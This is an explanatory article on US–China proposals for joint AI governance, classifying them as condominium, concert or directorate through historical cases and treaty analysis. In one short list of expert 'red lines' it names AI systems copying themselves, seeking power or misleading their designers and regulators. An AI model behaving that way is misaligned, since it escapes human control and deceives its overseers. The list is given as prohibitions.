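# US–China proposals for cooperation on AI, classified as condominium, concert or directorate

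## US–China proposals on AI and the questions to ask of them

US–China proposals on AI are plans for the United States and China to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence together. Officials, scientists and policy researchers have published many of them, from half-page summaries of diplomatic meetings to a draft treaty. The plans differ greatly in how much power they would give the two governments over everyone else, and few of their authors discuss this openly. Depending on the plan, the two governments might hold authority jointly (a condominium), consult each other and restrain themselves (a concert), decide on behalf of other states (a directorate), or do none of these.

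### Why these two countries

Most authors start from the premise that the United States and China lead in AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes them as ahead in AI investment, research, development and deployment, and as together responsible for most of the world's progress. Officials describe the two countries similarly. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called them "two leading AI powers" in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

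A lead would not by itself require cooperation. The case for cooperation also rests on the claim that neither country can make itself much safer by acting alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned with AI that far surpasses humans. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Werbach (2025) argues more generally that solving the hard problems of AI oversight will require both dominant countries.

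The same reasoning is an argument against a deal limited to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China halt without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. A deal therefore has to account for third states (all states other than the two) from the start, as future members or as targets. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly all third states to join a coalition led by the two powers. That forecast depends on the two countries' weight and on other governments coming to share the authors' view of the danger. Werbach is less sure that the two countries will keep their lead in advanced AI.

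Rivalry is another obstacle to cooperation. Washington restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War. They also compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns what each country tells its own companies and citizens, and because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the Trump administration rescinded the Biden executive order that was central to the American side of the comparison. It is harder to answer Werbach's caution that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence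 value, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the term similarly but also includes some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The term gives negotiators no fixed threshold, because the capabilities of the leading models change over time.

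Scher and colleagues set their limits in terms of compute instead. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Compute is easier to monitor because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. However, any compute limit becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year.

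### Four types of text

Statements by the two governments, including declarations, UN resolutions and readouts, come from people who can commit a state. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting and may differ from the other side's, as with the two readouts of the Geneva talks of May 2024. Such texts are political commitments. A government that ignores one may lose credibility, but no court can hold it to the wording. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note from the American Society of International Law, describes a UN resolution of March 2024 as containing goals and principles but creating no rules, starting no process for drafting a binding instrument and proposing no form of international governance. By contrast, the convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, the first binding international agreement on AI, requires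 its parties to take measures.

Other statements come out of Track II dialogues, which are talks between people who do not represent their governments, often scientists or former officials. (In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials take part as well.) Mishra (2024), in *From Competition to Cooperation*, cites a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. One series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants agreed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. A red line is a capability or behaviour that, in the parties' view, no AI system may ever have. The Beijing list has five:

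- copying or improving itself without human approval and help
- unduly increasing its own power
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently misleading designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these

The authority here comes from the participants' expertise. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended the series' Venice meeting, as did Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Governments may listen to these experts, but their signatures do not bind any state.

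Treaty proposals are written like law but have no legal force. Scher and colleagues' draft has definitions, a governing council, inspections and penalties, and would bind its members tightly if they ratified it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

In joint-project proposals, states would build advanced AI together to avoid racing each other to it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one such project, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of mental work. These plans, too, have only their authors' authority. They can overlap with treaty proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, lists the creation of a global AI development project among the conditions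 on which states might end their limits.

Across the four types, the proposals with more government backing are generally less detailed. The texts that governments have endorsed so far set out almost no institutions or procedures, and no government has adopted the draft that sets them out most fully. A plan for US–China rule inferred from the detailed texts should therefore not be attributed to either government.

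### Official contact up to mid-2024

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China joined its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to keep cooperating through existing forums. They set up no joint authority. Each country would make its own policies, and all accepted that approaches might differ.

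The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate, more practical statement made on the second day at Bletchley by a smaller group of governments and AI companies, including the US government, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. China had agreed with the other governments at Bletchley about the risks of AI, but it is not listed in this statement, either because it declined or because nobody asked it to join.

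Later that month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and affirmed that government experts from both sides should discuss the risks of advanced AI. On 21 March 2024, before those experts met, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that China was one of the 123 co-sponsors.

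The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, several technology and planning bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that the meeting produced no concrete decisions, deliverables or joint statement. Each side therefore described it separately.

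The two governments gave different accounts of their 2024 talks on AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the American side raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" and stressed open lines of communication as part of managing competition. According to the Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side protested against US "restrictions and repression" and favoured the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. A government that wants all UN members to write the rules is not, at least on paper, asking for joint rule by two powers.

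On 1 July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity, and this time the United States was a co-sponsor. Lederer treated the two resolutions as a sign that the rivals were cooperating on first steps. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese text largely symbolic and part of a "tug of war" for AI supremacy. Both readings fit the facts, since neither resolution is binding and both cover only civilian uses, so neither country gave up much by supporting them. On the day of the vote China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its role and then attacked a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI.

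The discussion soon included military uses of AI. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, suggested that future talks cover human control over nuclear weapons, and the two countries' presidents affirmed that principle in November 2024. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that meetings between Xi and President Donald Trump in 2026 reopened the official channel, with a government dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents.

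### Four questions

A text's type shows who backs it, but a reader needs the answers to four questions to tell what sort of joint rule it would create.

1. Who decides, and by what rule? A decision rule covers whose agreement is necessary and what happens without it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China must reach consensus, and a proposed change fails if it cannot. The default matters as much as the vote. The head of the draft's technical body may alter certain limits at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either power can undo an emergency measure by withholding consent.

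2. What do the parties hold or run in common? It could be an inspectorate, a budget, a laboratory or an AI system. It could also be nothing: two governments can make identical promises and each keep its own, without any shared decision. Scher and colleagues mix the two approaches. Their coalition has a common technical body and budget, while the United States and China also check on each other through their own parallel efforts.

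3. Who enforces against whom? Inward enforcement holds the two powers to their own promises, and outward enforcement applies to other states. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was inward: Washington and Moscow cut their own nuclear forces and verified each other's cuts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes it as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI. But the comparison misses half of what Scher and colleagues have in mind. Their non-proliferation measures aim mainly at states outside the agreement, starting with export controls on chips. Sanctions could follow, and in the last resort members could disrupt a project by other means.

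4. What may a third state do, and what must it accept? It might have a vote, a right to speak, a chance to join later, or only a duty to comply. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member state that wants to run training above $10^{22}$ FLOP generally needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. The council may invite other members to join its debates, which is not the same as a vote. Ordinary diplomacy raises the question too. After the May 2026 summit, Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, warned that allies might get a briefing afterwards and no consultation beforehand.

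Authors often leave one or more of these questions unanswered, and those should be recorded as unanswered. For example, the signatories of the Beijing statement on red lines wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, and they wanted countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules up to standard. That answers part of the enforcement question, since a country whose rules fell short would be denied market access. But they did not say who would write the standards, appoint the auditors or settle disputes. A reader might assume that the United Nations would, because the signatories asked for inclusive governance, or that the United States and China would, because most frontier developers are there, but either assumption would attribute to the signatories an arrangement they did not propose.

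An omission is also more informative in a draft treaty than in a readout. People who draft a treaty article by article have every chance to name a decision-maker. Officials who write a readout choose what to publish, so they may leave out subjects that were discussed. The Chinese summary of the Geneva talks, for example, doesn't mention the misuse of AI, although the American summary shows that the subject came up.

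## What condominium, concert and directorate mean

Co-management means that great powers share responsibility for a matter that also affects other states. Condominium, concert and directorate are three forms of it.

In a condominium, two or more states hold joint authority over one object and exercise it through shared organs or by mutual consent. In a concert, great powers consult regularly, decide by consensus and restrain themselves, without a standing authority over others. In a directorate, a small group of powers makes decisions among themselves and expects or compels other states to comply. Parallel restraint, in which each state limits its own conduct in the same way as the other without a shared decision, is none of these.

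The table gives the answers to the four questions for two powers, with each model in its pure form.

| | Condominium | Concert | Directorate | Parallel restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and what happens without agreement? | Both together. Without agreement, neither may act on the object. | Both, by consensus after consulting. Without agreement, each remains free to act but usually holds back. | The two among themselves. Without agreement, they impose nothing on others. | Each alone. They need no agreement. |
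| What do they hold or run in common? | The object, or the authority over it | Regular meetings and an understanding about restraint | A policy towards other states, sometimes with a body to apply it | Nothing |
| Who enforces against whom? | The joint organs, against anyone under the joint authority | Each power restrains itself, under pressure from the other | The two powers, against other states | Each government, against its own companies and officials |
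| What may a third state do, and what must it accept? | It has no say over the object. Its citizens must follow the joint rules if they use it. | The powers may consult it or leave it out. It has no standing duty to obey. | It must comply or bear a cost. | It has no new duties. |

Real arrangements often combine these types. If two powers ran a laboratory together and forced other states to close theirs, their arrangement would be a condominium over the laboratory and a directorate over the other states.

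### How scholars use the words

Scholars use these terms less strictly. *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the theorist Hedley Bull's book on how states keep order with no government above them, lists six roles of the great powers and puts two of the terms together in the sixth, "A Great Power Concert or Condominium". Bull's notes to that chapter, "The Great Powers and International Order", refer readers to a longer analysis by Carsten Holbraad in *Super powers and world order*, a 1971 collection on how the United States, the Soviet Union and perhaps China might share influence. The same collection also uses "concert" in a very broad sense, to mean a temporary political agreement between two or more states. By that definition, almost any joint communiqué from Washington and Beijing would be a concert.

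This looseness seems to have been common at the time. According to *Coral Bell and the concert of power*, an essay on a strategist who knew Bull in London, Bull's circle often mentioned the idea but rarely discussed it at length.

Bull drew a different distinction, summarised in an essay from E-International Relations. Great powers can serve order by managing their relations with one another, or they can exploit their greater power over the rest of the world. A concert, as defined above, is mostly a way to do the first, and a directorate is a way to do the second.

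In *From Balance to Concert*, the political scientist Jervis (1985) finds only three concerts in modern history: 1815–1854, 1919–1920 and 1945–1946. The last two coincide with the Paris peace settlement and the founding of the United Nations, when great powers also set terms for everyone else. Jervis was looking at how the great powers treated each other, and someone looking at how they treated smaller states may choose another word for the same years. Ian Clark, a later theorist, describes even the Concert of Europe as a collective hegemony, meaning leadership by a group of states that the rest accept as legitimate.

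Both descriptions can be correct, because a group of powers can show restraint towards each other while dominating outsiders. The label has to describe a relationship between particular states, so an era or institution may need two labels.

### Condominium: the New Hebrides

In law, a condominium is territory over which two or more states jointly hold sovereignty. In political writing, the word usually means two superpowers running the world, or part of it, together.

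The political sense of "condominium" can include arrangements with no joint authority. Roberts, in *Responsibility to Protect*, quotes a historian who called a wartime plan by the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov an "Anglo-Soviet strategic condominium in Europe". But Litvinov wanted each great power to take responsibility for its own security zone so that the powers would stay out of each other's way, which is nearly the opposite of joint rule. Jervis similarly argues that joint decisions for the whole of Germany after 1945 would have caused more tension than letting each side control its own part. If the United States and China each supervised AI among their own partners, they would have spheres of influence rather than a condominium.

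One example of joint rule is the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, a group of Pacific islands that Britain and France administered together from 1906 to 1980. The founding convention, reproduced in the Pacific Islands Treaty Series (1906), made the islands a "region of joint influence". A fuller protocol followed in 1914, published by HM Stationery Office as *Protocol Respecting the New Hebrides* (1922). The protocol's opening article does not go as far as the lawyers' definition of a condominium. Each power kept sovereignty over its own nationals, and neither could exercise separate authority over the islands.

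Each government appointed a High Commissioner, who delegated authority to a Resident Commissioner in the territory. Together the High Commissioners could make regulations that bound every inhabitant, with penalties of up to a month's confinement or a £20 fine. The two sides ran posts, ports, public works and public health jointly. They paid for most of this out of local taxes, which the High Commissioners set together, and each government covered half of any shortfall. The police, however, were divided into two corps of equal strength, each under one Resident Commissioner, and came under joint direction only when the two sides needed to use them together. In Hansard's *British and French Commissioners*, an extract from the official record of the British Parliament, a minister says the commissioners were jointly responsible for governing the territory and separately responsible for matters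 of solely British or solely French concern.

The protocol included ways to resolve deadlock in the courts. The Joint Court had three judges. Britain and France appointed one each and invited the King of Spain to name the president, who could be neither British nor French. If one government complained about the president and the other disagreed, the king would decide. Where a British and a French official shared a district with one lower court for islanders, they took turns presiding for thirty days at a time and drew lots to decide who went first. The articles on administration, however, provided no outsider to break a tie between the commissioners, so they could issue a joint regulation only if both agreed.

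Citizens of third states had the same rights and duties as British and French citizens, but had to choose the British or the French legal system within a month of arriving. If they did not, the Resident Commissioners chose for them. The indigenous islanders had the least say, although they had the most at stake. They could not become British or French, yet the joint regulations bound them. Two islanders sat in each of the lower courts, but they could only advise.

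The joint parts of the system shrank over time. Woodward (2014) reports in *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides* that the presidency of the Joint Court lapsed in 1939. When Woodward joined the British administration in 1953, there was a British judge, a French judge, and two residencies with separate staffs and an informal understanding that their flags would fly at the same height. Officials had planned a joint police barracks and prison, but according to the University of Auckland Library, neither was built and each side kept its own.

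Joint rule faced a serious test in June 1980, seven weeks before independence. Separatists under Jimmy Stevens, supported by some French landowners, were in revolt on the island of Espiritu Santo. Then an opposition politician was shot dead during a demonstration on Tanna. The islands' elected government asked for British and French forces, and both Resident Commissioners agreed to recommend them. The British minister Peter Blaker described what followed (Hansard, 1980). France sent gendarmes from New Caledonia and informed Britain as they left. Britain decided to send Royal Marines to match them, and informed France beforehand. France withdrew its gendarmes on 12 June.

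The next day Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, urged the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, to send a matching contingent again so that the force would be joint. According to a British telegram, Eilbeck's *New Hebrides* (1980), Giscard did not object to the British troops but was reluctant to send French ones. Two days later the French Resident Commissioner formally protested about the Marines anyway.

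In Parliament a Conservative member asked Blaker what lawful authority British troops would have against the secessionists if France refused to agree. Blaker said Britain was acting within the 1914 protocol but admitted that the legal position was difficult, because a condominium must assume that "the two parties act in co-operation". The two governments did later cooperate again. According to the Hansard record for 24 July 1980, their ministers agreed on 19 July that independence would go ahead on schedule, and British and French troops moved into Santo together a few days later. The secession continued after independence, when about 200 soldiers from Papua New Guinea, a third state, were preparing to deal with the secessionists, according to the newspaper report *Vanuatu to deport foreigners*.

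A refusal by either side prevented joint action, as it was supposed to, but not separate action, because each government still had its own forces. A joint US–China office for AI would have the same weakness if its inspectors and computers remained under two national commands.

### Concert: Europe after 1815

After Napoleon's defeat, the European great powers tried to settle disputes together. Jervis defines their concert by an unusually high and deliberate level of cooperation, in which states "did not play the game as hard as they could". A state in a concert passes up gains it could have made, expecting the others to do likewise, whereas in an ordinary balance of power it holds back because others will stop it.

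Consultation began with the Quadruple Alliance of 1815, whose members promised to hold periodic conferences on their common interests and the peace of Europe. The Concert had little formal structure, and the reference article *Concert of Europe* calls it as much "a state of mind" as a formal organisation. Even so, the habit of meeting created something like a decision rule, under which the powers did not regard a change to the status quo as legitimate until they had all agreed to it, often at a conference. A state that wanted their approval had to moderate its demands in advance.

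No power had to attend the Concert's conferences. Britain often stayed away because it thought others used them to coerce members or to make their own national aims look respectable. George Canning, the British foreign secretary, joked that conferences were useless if the powers agreed and dangerous if they did not. More conservative powers wanted the Concert to authorise interventions against revolutions, which Britain also opposed. The need for consensus therefore limited collective action, and a power that disagreed could withdraw from the whole procedure without breaking a law.

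The powers also promised not to profit from joint action. When Britain, France and Russia agreed to act together over Greek independence, they promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or commercial advantages that other nations could not equally obtain. Five powers made a similar promise about Belgium. Jervis concedes that the powers repeated such phrases so often that they may have become a ritual, but he thinks no state could lightly go back on them.

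Those same agreements show how the Concert treated smaller or weaker states. Britain, France and Russia were forcing Turkey to give up Greece. The great powers usually negotiated with Turkey as a group, both to put more pressure on it and to stop any of them from making a private deal. In this case they acted as a concert among themselves but like a directorate towards Turkey, although they had no permanent body with authority over it.

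How long this restraint lasted is debatable. Jervis dates the Concert to 1815–1854 but says that its strongest form was over by 1822. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the formal Concert broke down early because Russia and Austria feared liberal revolution and Britain did not. It also argues that what remained failed to prevent several wars between great powers.

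Jervis's analysis also contains a problem for any concert of only two powers. He treats cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating in a single round, although both would do better if neither cheated. Write $T$ for the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual competition and $S$ for being cheated. In a prisoner's dilemma

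$$T > R > P > S.$$

Cooperation is more likely if $T$ is only slightly above $R$, $S$ is only slightly below $P$, and $P$ is far below $R$. Having several powers helps with the first two conditions. When one power cheats, the others can oppose it, which lowers $T$, and support the victim, which raises $S$. With only two powers, no other state is strong enough to do either. Jervis concludes that cooperation that relies on this protection needs more than two major states, and suggests that the lack of such protection helped to end US–Soviet cooperation so quickly after the Second World War.

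Two states can still meet the definition of a concert if they consult regularly, seek consensus and show restraint. But they need a substitute for the missing third parties, such as good verification or a strong fear of the consequences if cooperation failed.

Present-day advocates of a concert want something looser than Jervis describes. *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), by Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, proposes a global "consultative, not a decision-making, body". It would give the great powers a private place to bargain, develop new rules and build support for common initiatives, while leaving operations such as peacekeeping to others. Such a concert only prepares decisions, whereas in Jervis's Concert the powers' assent itself settled whether a change was legitimate. A proposal for regular US–China consultation can fit either version, as long as the two governments are trying to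 reach agreement and not merely exchanging complaints.

### Directorate: the Security Council

In 1919 the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy, known as the Council of Four, settled the main terms of peace with Germany in private. Smaller allies could argue their cases but did not sit on the Council. Germany had little choice but to sign. The Council was a temporary directorate with no general power over states outside the settlement.

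The UN Security Council is more permanent. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* describes the original vision of the United Nations as a system that would harness power to achieve order, and not only promote cooperation. According to a paper from RAND, a US research organisation, Franklin Roosevelt took the Concert of Europe as a guide when designing the Council. The Council resembles the Concert but also places a legal duty on other members, which the Concert did not. Under the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions or the use of force.

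The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. Each of the five can therefore block enforcement against itself while voting for enforcement against others. If they disagree, the Council does nothing, and *The New Concert of Powers* describes it as regularly paralysed.

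Even so, the Council is not a pure directorate of the five. The five need votes from at least four elected members to reach the required nine, so seven of the ten elected members could block them by withholding support. A council of only the United States and China would have no such check.

The legal scholar Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements like this, in which smaller states accept that the great powers have special rights and the law records those rights. That acceptance affects how a directorate works but not whether an arrangement counts as one, because a directorate can rely on other states' consent to its leadership as well as on threats.

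The words "expects or compels" need a lower limit, because otherwise every joint appeal to other states would count as a directorate. Two governments that invite others to adopt a rule, and do nothing to those that refuse, are only giving advice. Drafting a treaty for others to join, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, goes further, although a state can still stay out. In the clearest cases of a directorate, the powers decide first and penalize states that refuse.

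### A hard case: the 1973 agreement

On 22 June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war*, which the United Nations published in 1974. Critics called it a condominium of the two superpowers, but its eight articles support a different label.

Most of the duties concerned restraint. The two governments agreed to act in ways that would prevent dangerous crises and avoid military confrontation. They would not threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or other countries in circumstances that might endanger peace. Under Article IV, if there appeared to be a risk of nuclear conflict, the two would "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it.

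Article IV also gave the critics their best evidence. It covered risks that arose from relations between other countries, if those might draw in the superpowers. Washington and Moscow could thus discuss a crisis between two other countries without inviting either of them. Article V allowed but did not require each superpower to inform the United Nations, its allies or anyone else about the talks. A US State Department account, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), stated that the United States would of course apply this clause to its allies. An ally could reasonably still worry, since being informed about the talks would not give it a part in them.

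None of this amounts to joint authority, because the agreement created no shared body and gave neither side a veto over the other. If consultations failed, each government could act as it saw fit within its existing obligations. Article VI preserved the right of self-defence, the UN Charter and both sides' commitments to allies. The agreement imposed no new duties on third states and no penalties on them or the superpowers.

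Judged by its text, the agreement comes closest to a concert. It is a weak one because it required talks only when a crisis threatened and set no rule for reaching consensus. Critics feared a directorate, in which the two superpowers would settle other countries' affairs without consulting them. "Every effort" could have included joint pressure on a smaller state, but the agreement neither required that pressure nor said what form it might take. The label should depend on what the parties agreed to do. Henry Kissinger, the American official most closely involved, thought the agreement only "marginally useful", according to Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

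The same reasoning applies to a modern text that attracts the same charge. Third states may have good reason to be alarmed by a bilateral meeting, but their alarm is evidence of how they see the two powers, not of a shared organ or a power to compel.

### One invented rule on training runs

To see how the three categories differ, suppose the United States and China each adopt a rule that no developer on its territory may start a training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP until that country's government has approved the developer's safety plan. The threshold is about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

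Under parallel restraint, the American government decides whether a training run in the United States goes ahead, and the Chinese government decides whether one in China does. Neither decision depends on the other, even if diplomats negotiated identical wording for the two governments' promises. Inspections could make each side more confident that the other was keeping its promise, but each government would still decide alone.

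Now add a clause on consultation:

> The two governments meet every three months, discuss planned runs before approving them, and change the threshold only by consensus.

The arrangement becomes a concert. An American run still needs only $a = 1$, so China has no veto over it, but American officials must now hear China's objections first and may decide to wait. The two governments also make one decision jointly, on the threshold, which stays at $10^{26}$ if they cannot agree. A weaker clause that only required each government to notify the other of new runs would leave the arrangement as parallel restraint with added communication.

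The next clause creates a joint office:

> No run above the threshold may start in either country until a joint office has licensed it, and the office issues a licence only if its American and Chinese directors both approve.

A run in either country now needs

$$a \times c = 1.$$

If either director refuses, the training run cannot lawfully start. The two governments hold joint authority over permission to train above the threshold, so the arrangement is a condominium over that permission, but not over AI in general. Each government still decides everything below the threshold on its own.

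The design of the office determines whether authority is joint and how strong each side's veto is. If the directors could only advise and each government made the final decision, the arrangement would be a concert. A neutral third director with a casting vote, like the Spanish king's nominee on the Joint Court, would keep the authority joint but remove each side's veto. If a licence took effect automatically after sixty days without a reply, a director would have to refuse openly to stop a run, which is politically harder than not answering.

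Finally, the two governments add a clause about everyone else:

> Both governments will deny advanced AI chips to any state that refuses to apply the rule.

This clause makes the two countries a directorate, because they decided the rule between themselves and a third state must now accept it or lose access to chips. The joint office remains, so the arrangement is a condominium over large training runs in both countries and a directorate towards the rest of the world.

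The arrangement would still be a directorate without the office, as long as the consultations and the chip denial continued. The two powers must decide together to put pressure on other states, but they don't have to administer anything jointly. If Washington and Beijing each restricted chip exports for its own reasons, a third state might suffer the same shortage, but the two would not be acting as a directorate. The arrangement would also stop being a directorate if third states could vote on the rule before it applied to them, since the two powers would no longer be deciding between themselves.

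In a real proposal these clauses may be far apart, with the joint office in one article and the export controls in an annex. Preambles tend to be about cooperation and shared benefit, so a reader who classifies the plan from its preamble will probably call it a concert and miss these clauses.

### Are the models too old or too loose?

None of the historical examples involved a technology that private companies develop and that people can copy across borders. Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, considers how to learn from the Concert of Europe when a modern concert would have to be different. Humphreys proposes treating the concert as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that scholars compare with real cases. Even a poor match is useful because it shows where the case departs from the model. An AI proposal can therefore be classified without resembling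 the Europe of 1815, as long as it contains answers to the four questions that can be compared with the table.

The objection that these terms are too loose is stronger, since people use them for very different things. Latham (2024), in *A 'Concert' for a new era*, for instance, cites both the Concert of Europe and the liberal order after the Cold War as models for a new concert of major powers. The Concert of Europe joined several rivals of roughly similar standing, while one country had by far the most power in the order after 1991, so a term that covers both is of little use for classifying proposals.

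With narrower definitions, two readers who disagree about a label can go back to the clauses they relied on and argue about who holds a veto or what happens to a state that refuses. Sometimes the text will not settle the matter, and the right label is then "unclear" or "none of the three". A reader who dislikes the word "condominium" because of its colonial past can drop it and still record who holds a veto and what happens to a state that refuses.

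Calling a US–China plan a "concert" gives no reason to expect it to last as long as the Concert of Europe did. Jervis argues that concerts form only after a major war against a state that tried to dominate the others. Such a war leaves the victors with close ties, a common enemy to watch and a strong dislike of further fighting. Washington and Beijing have no comparable recent experience. Fear of an AI disaster might have some of the same effects if both governments felt it strongly enough, but that is a guess and not part of the definition.

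Another limit of the comparison with the New Hebrides is that a trained AI model is a file, which can be copied and moved. Two governments can govern islands jointly for decades because islands stay in place, but once someone copies a model to a third country, its joint owners lose control of that copy. Joint authority over AI is therefore easier to imagine over things that are hard to move or duplicate, such as a data centre, a stock of chips or the licence to begin a large training run.

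## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. People on both sides have since called it a foundation for further cooperation on AI.

### The wording

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also thought their countries should develop military AI in general in a "prudent and responsible manner", according to the same readout.

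China's foreign ministry posted two accounts the following morning. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the sentence on nuclear weapons almost word for word, except that the presidents "stressed" the need where the American text has "affirmed". It does not mention military AI in general. The second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), is a spokesperson's summary posted less than four hours later. It uses "affirmed", includes the passage on military AI, and lists both points among the "common understandings" reached in Lima. The change of verb may just be a translator's choice. By midday the two governments' English texts on AI matched closely, which they had not done after the Geneva talks six months earlier.

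None of these texts mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) states the connection explicitly, reporting that humans should have control "instead of AI".

By affirming the need to maintain human control, the two governments stated a shared belief, which is weaker than promising to act. The word "maintain" implies that humans already have this control, so neither side had to change anything. As with other readouts, the commitment is only political. If either government announced that it was handing launch decisions to a machine, the other could cite the statement against it.

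Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also made modest claims for the statement. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control was a straightforward principle to start with. He hoped it would lead to joint work on AI safety and on reducing nuclear risk, by which he meant avoiding mistakes and miscalculation rather than limiting the number of weapons. He did not think anyone was about to put AI in charge of a nuclear arsenal. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might prove unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and on that view much of the statement's value lay in the agreement itself.

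Sullivan would not predict further steps. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming team had promised to carry out the agreement, he answered "obviously not". Fourteen months later, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called the sentence the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, but conceded that it may sound like low-hanging fruit.

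### Where the formula came from

The United States had committed itself to the principle before China did, and in broader terms. In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy.

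In November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the two would promise not to use AI to control nuclear warheads or autonomous weapons such as drones. Biden and Xi agreed only to talk. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* found this unsurprising, since the two governments had rarely discussed military AI and even a non-binding statement was an ambitious goal. The United States had already made the commitment on its own, so it would have given up nothing by repeating it with China.

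China's reluctance may have had more to do with who wrote the rules than with nuclear weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), an analyst named Zhao said China was determined to use diplomacy to counter American efforts to set standards for military AI. Zhao added that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged.

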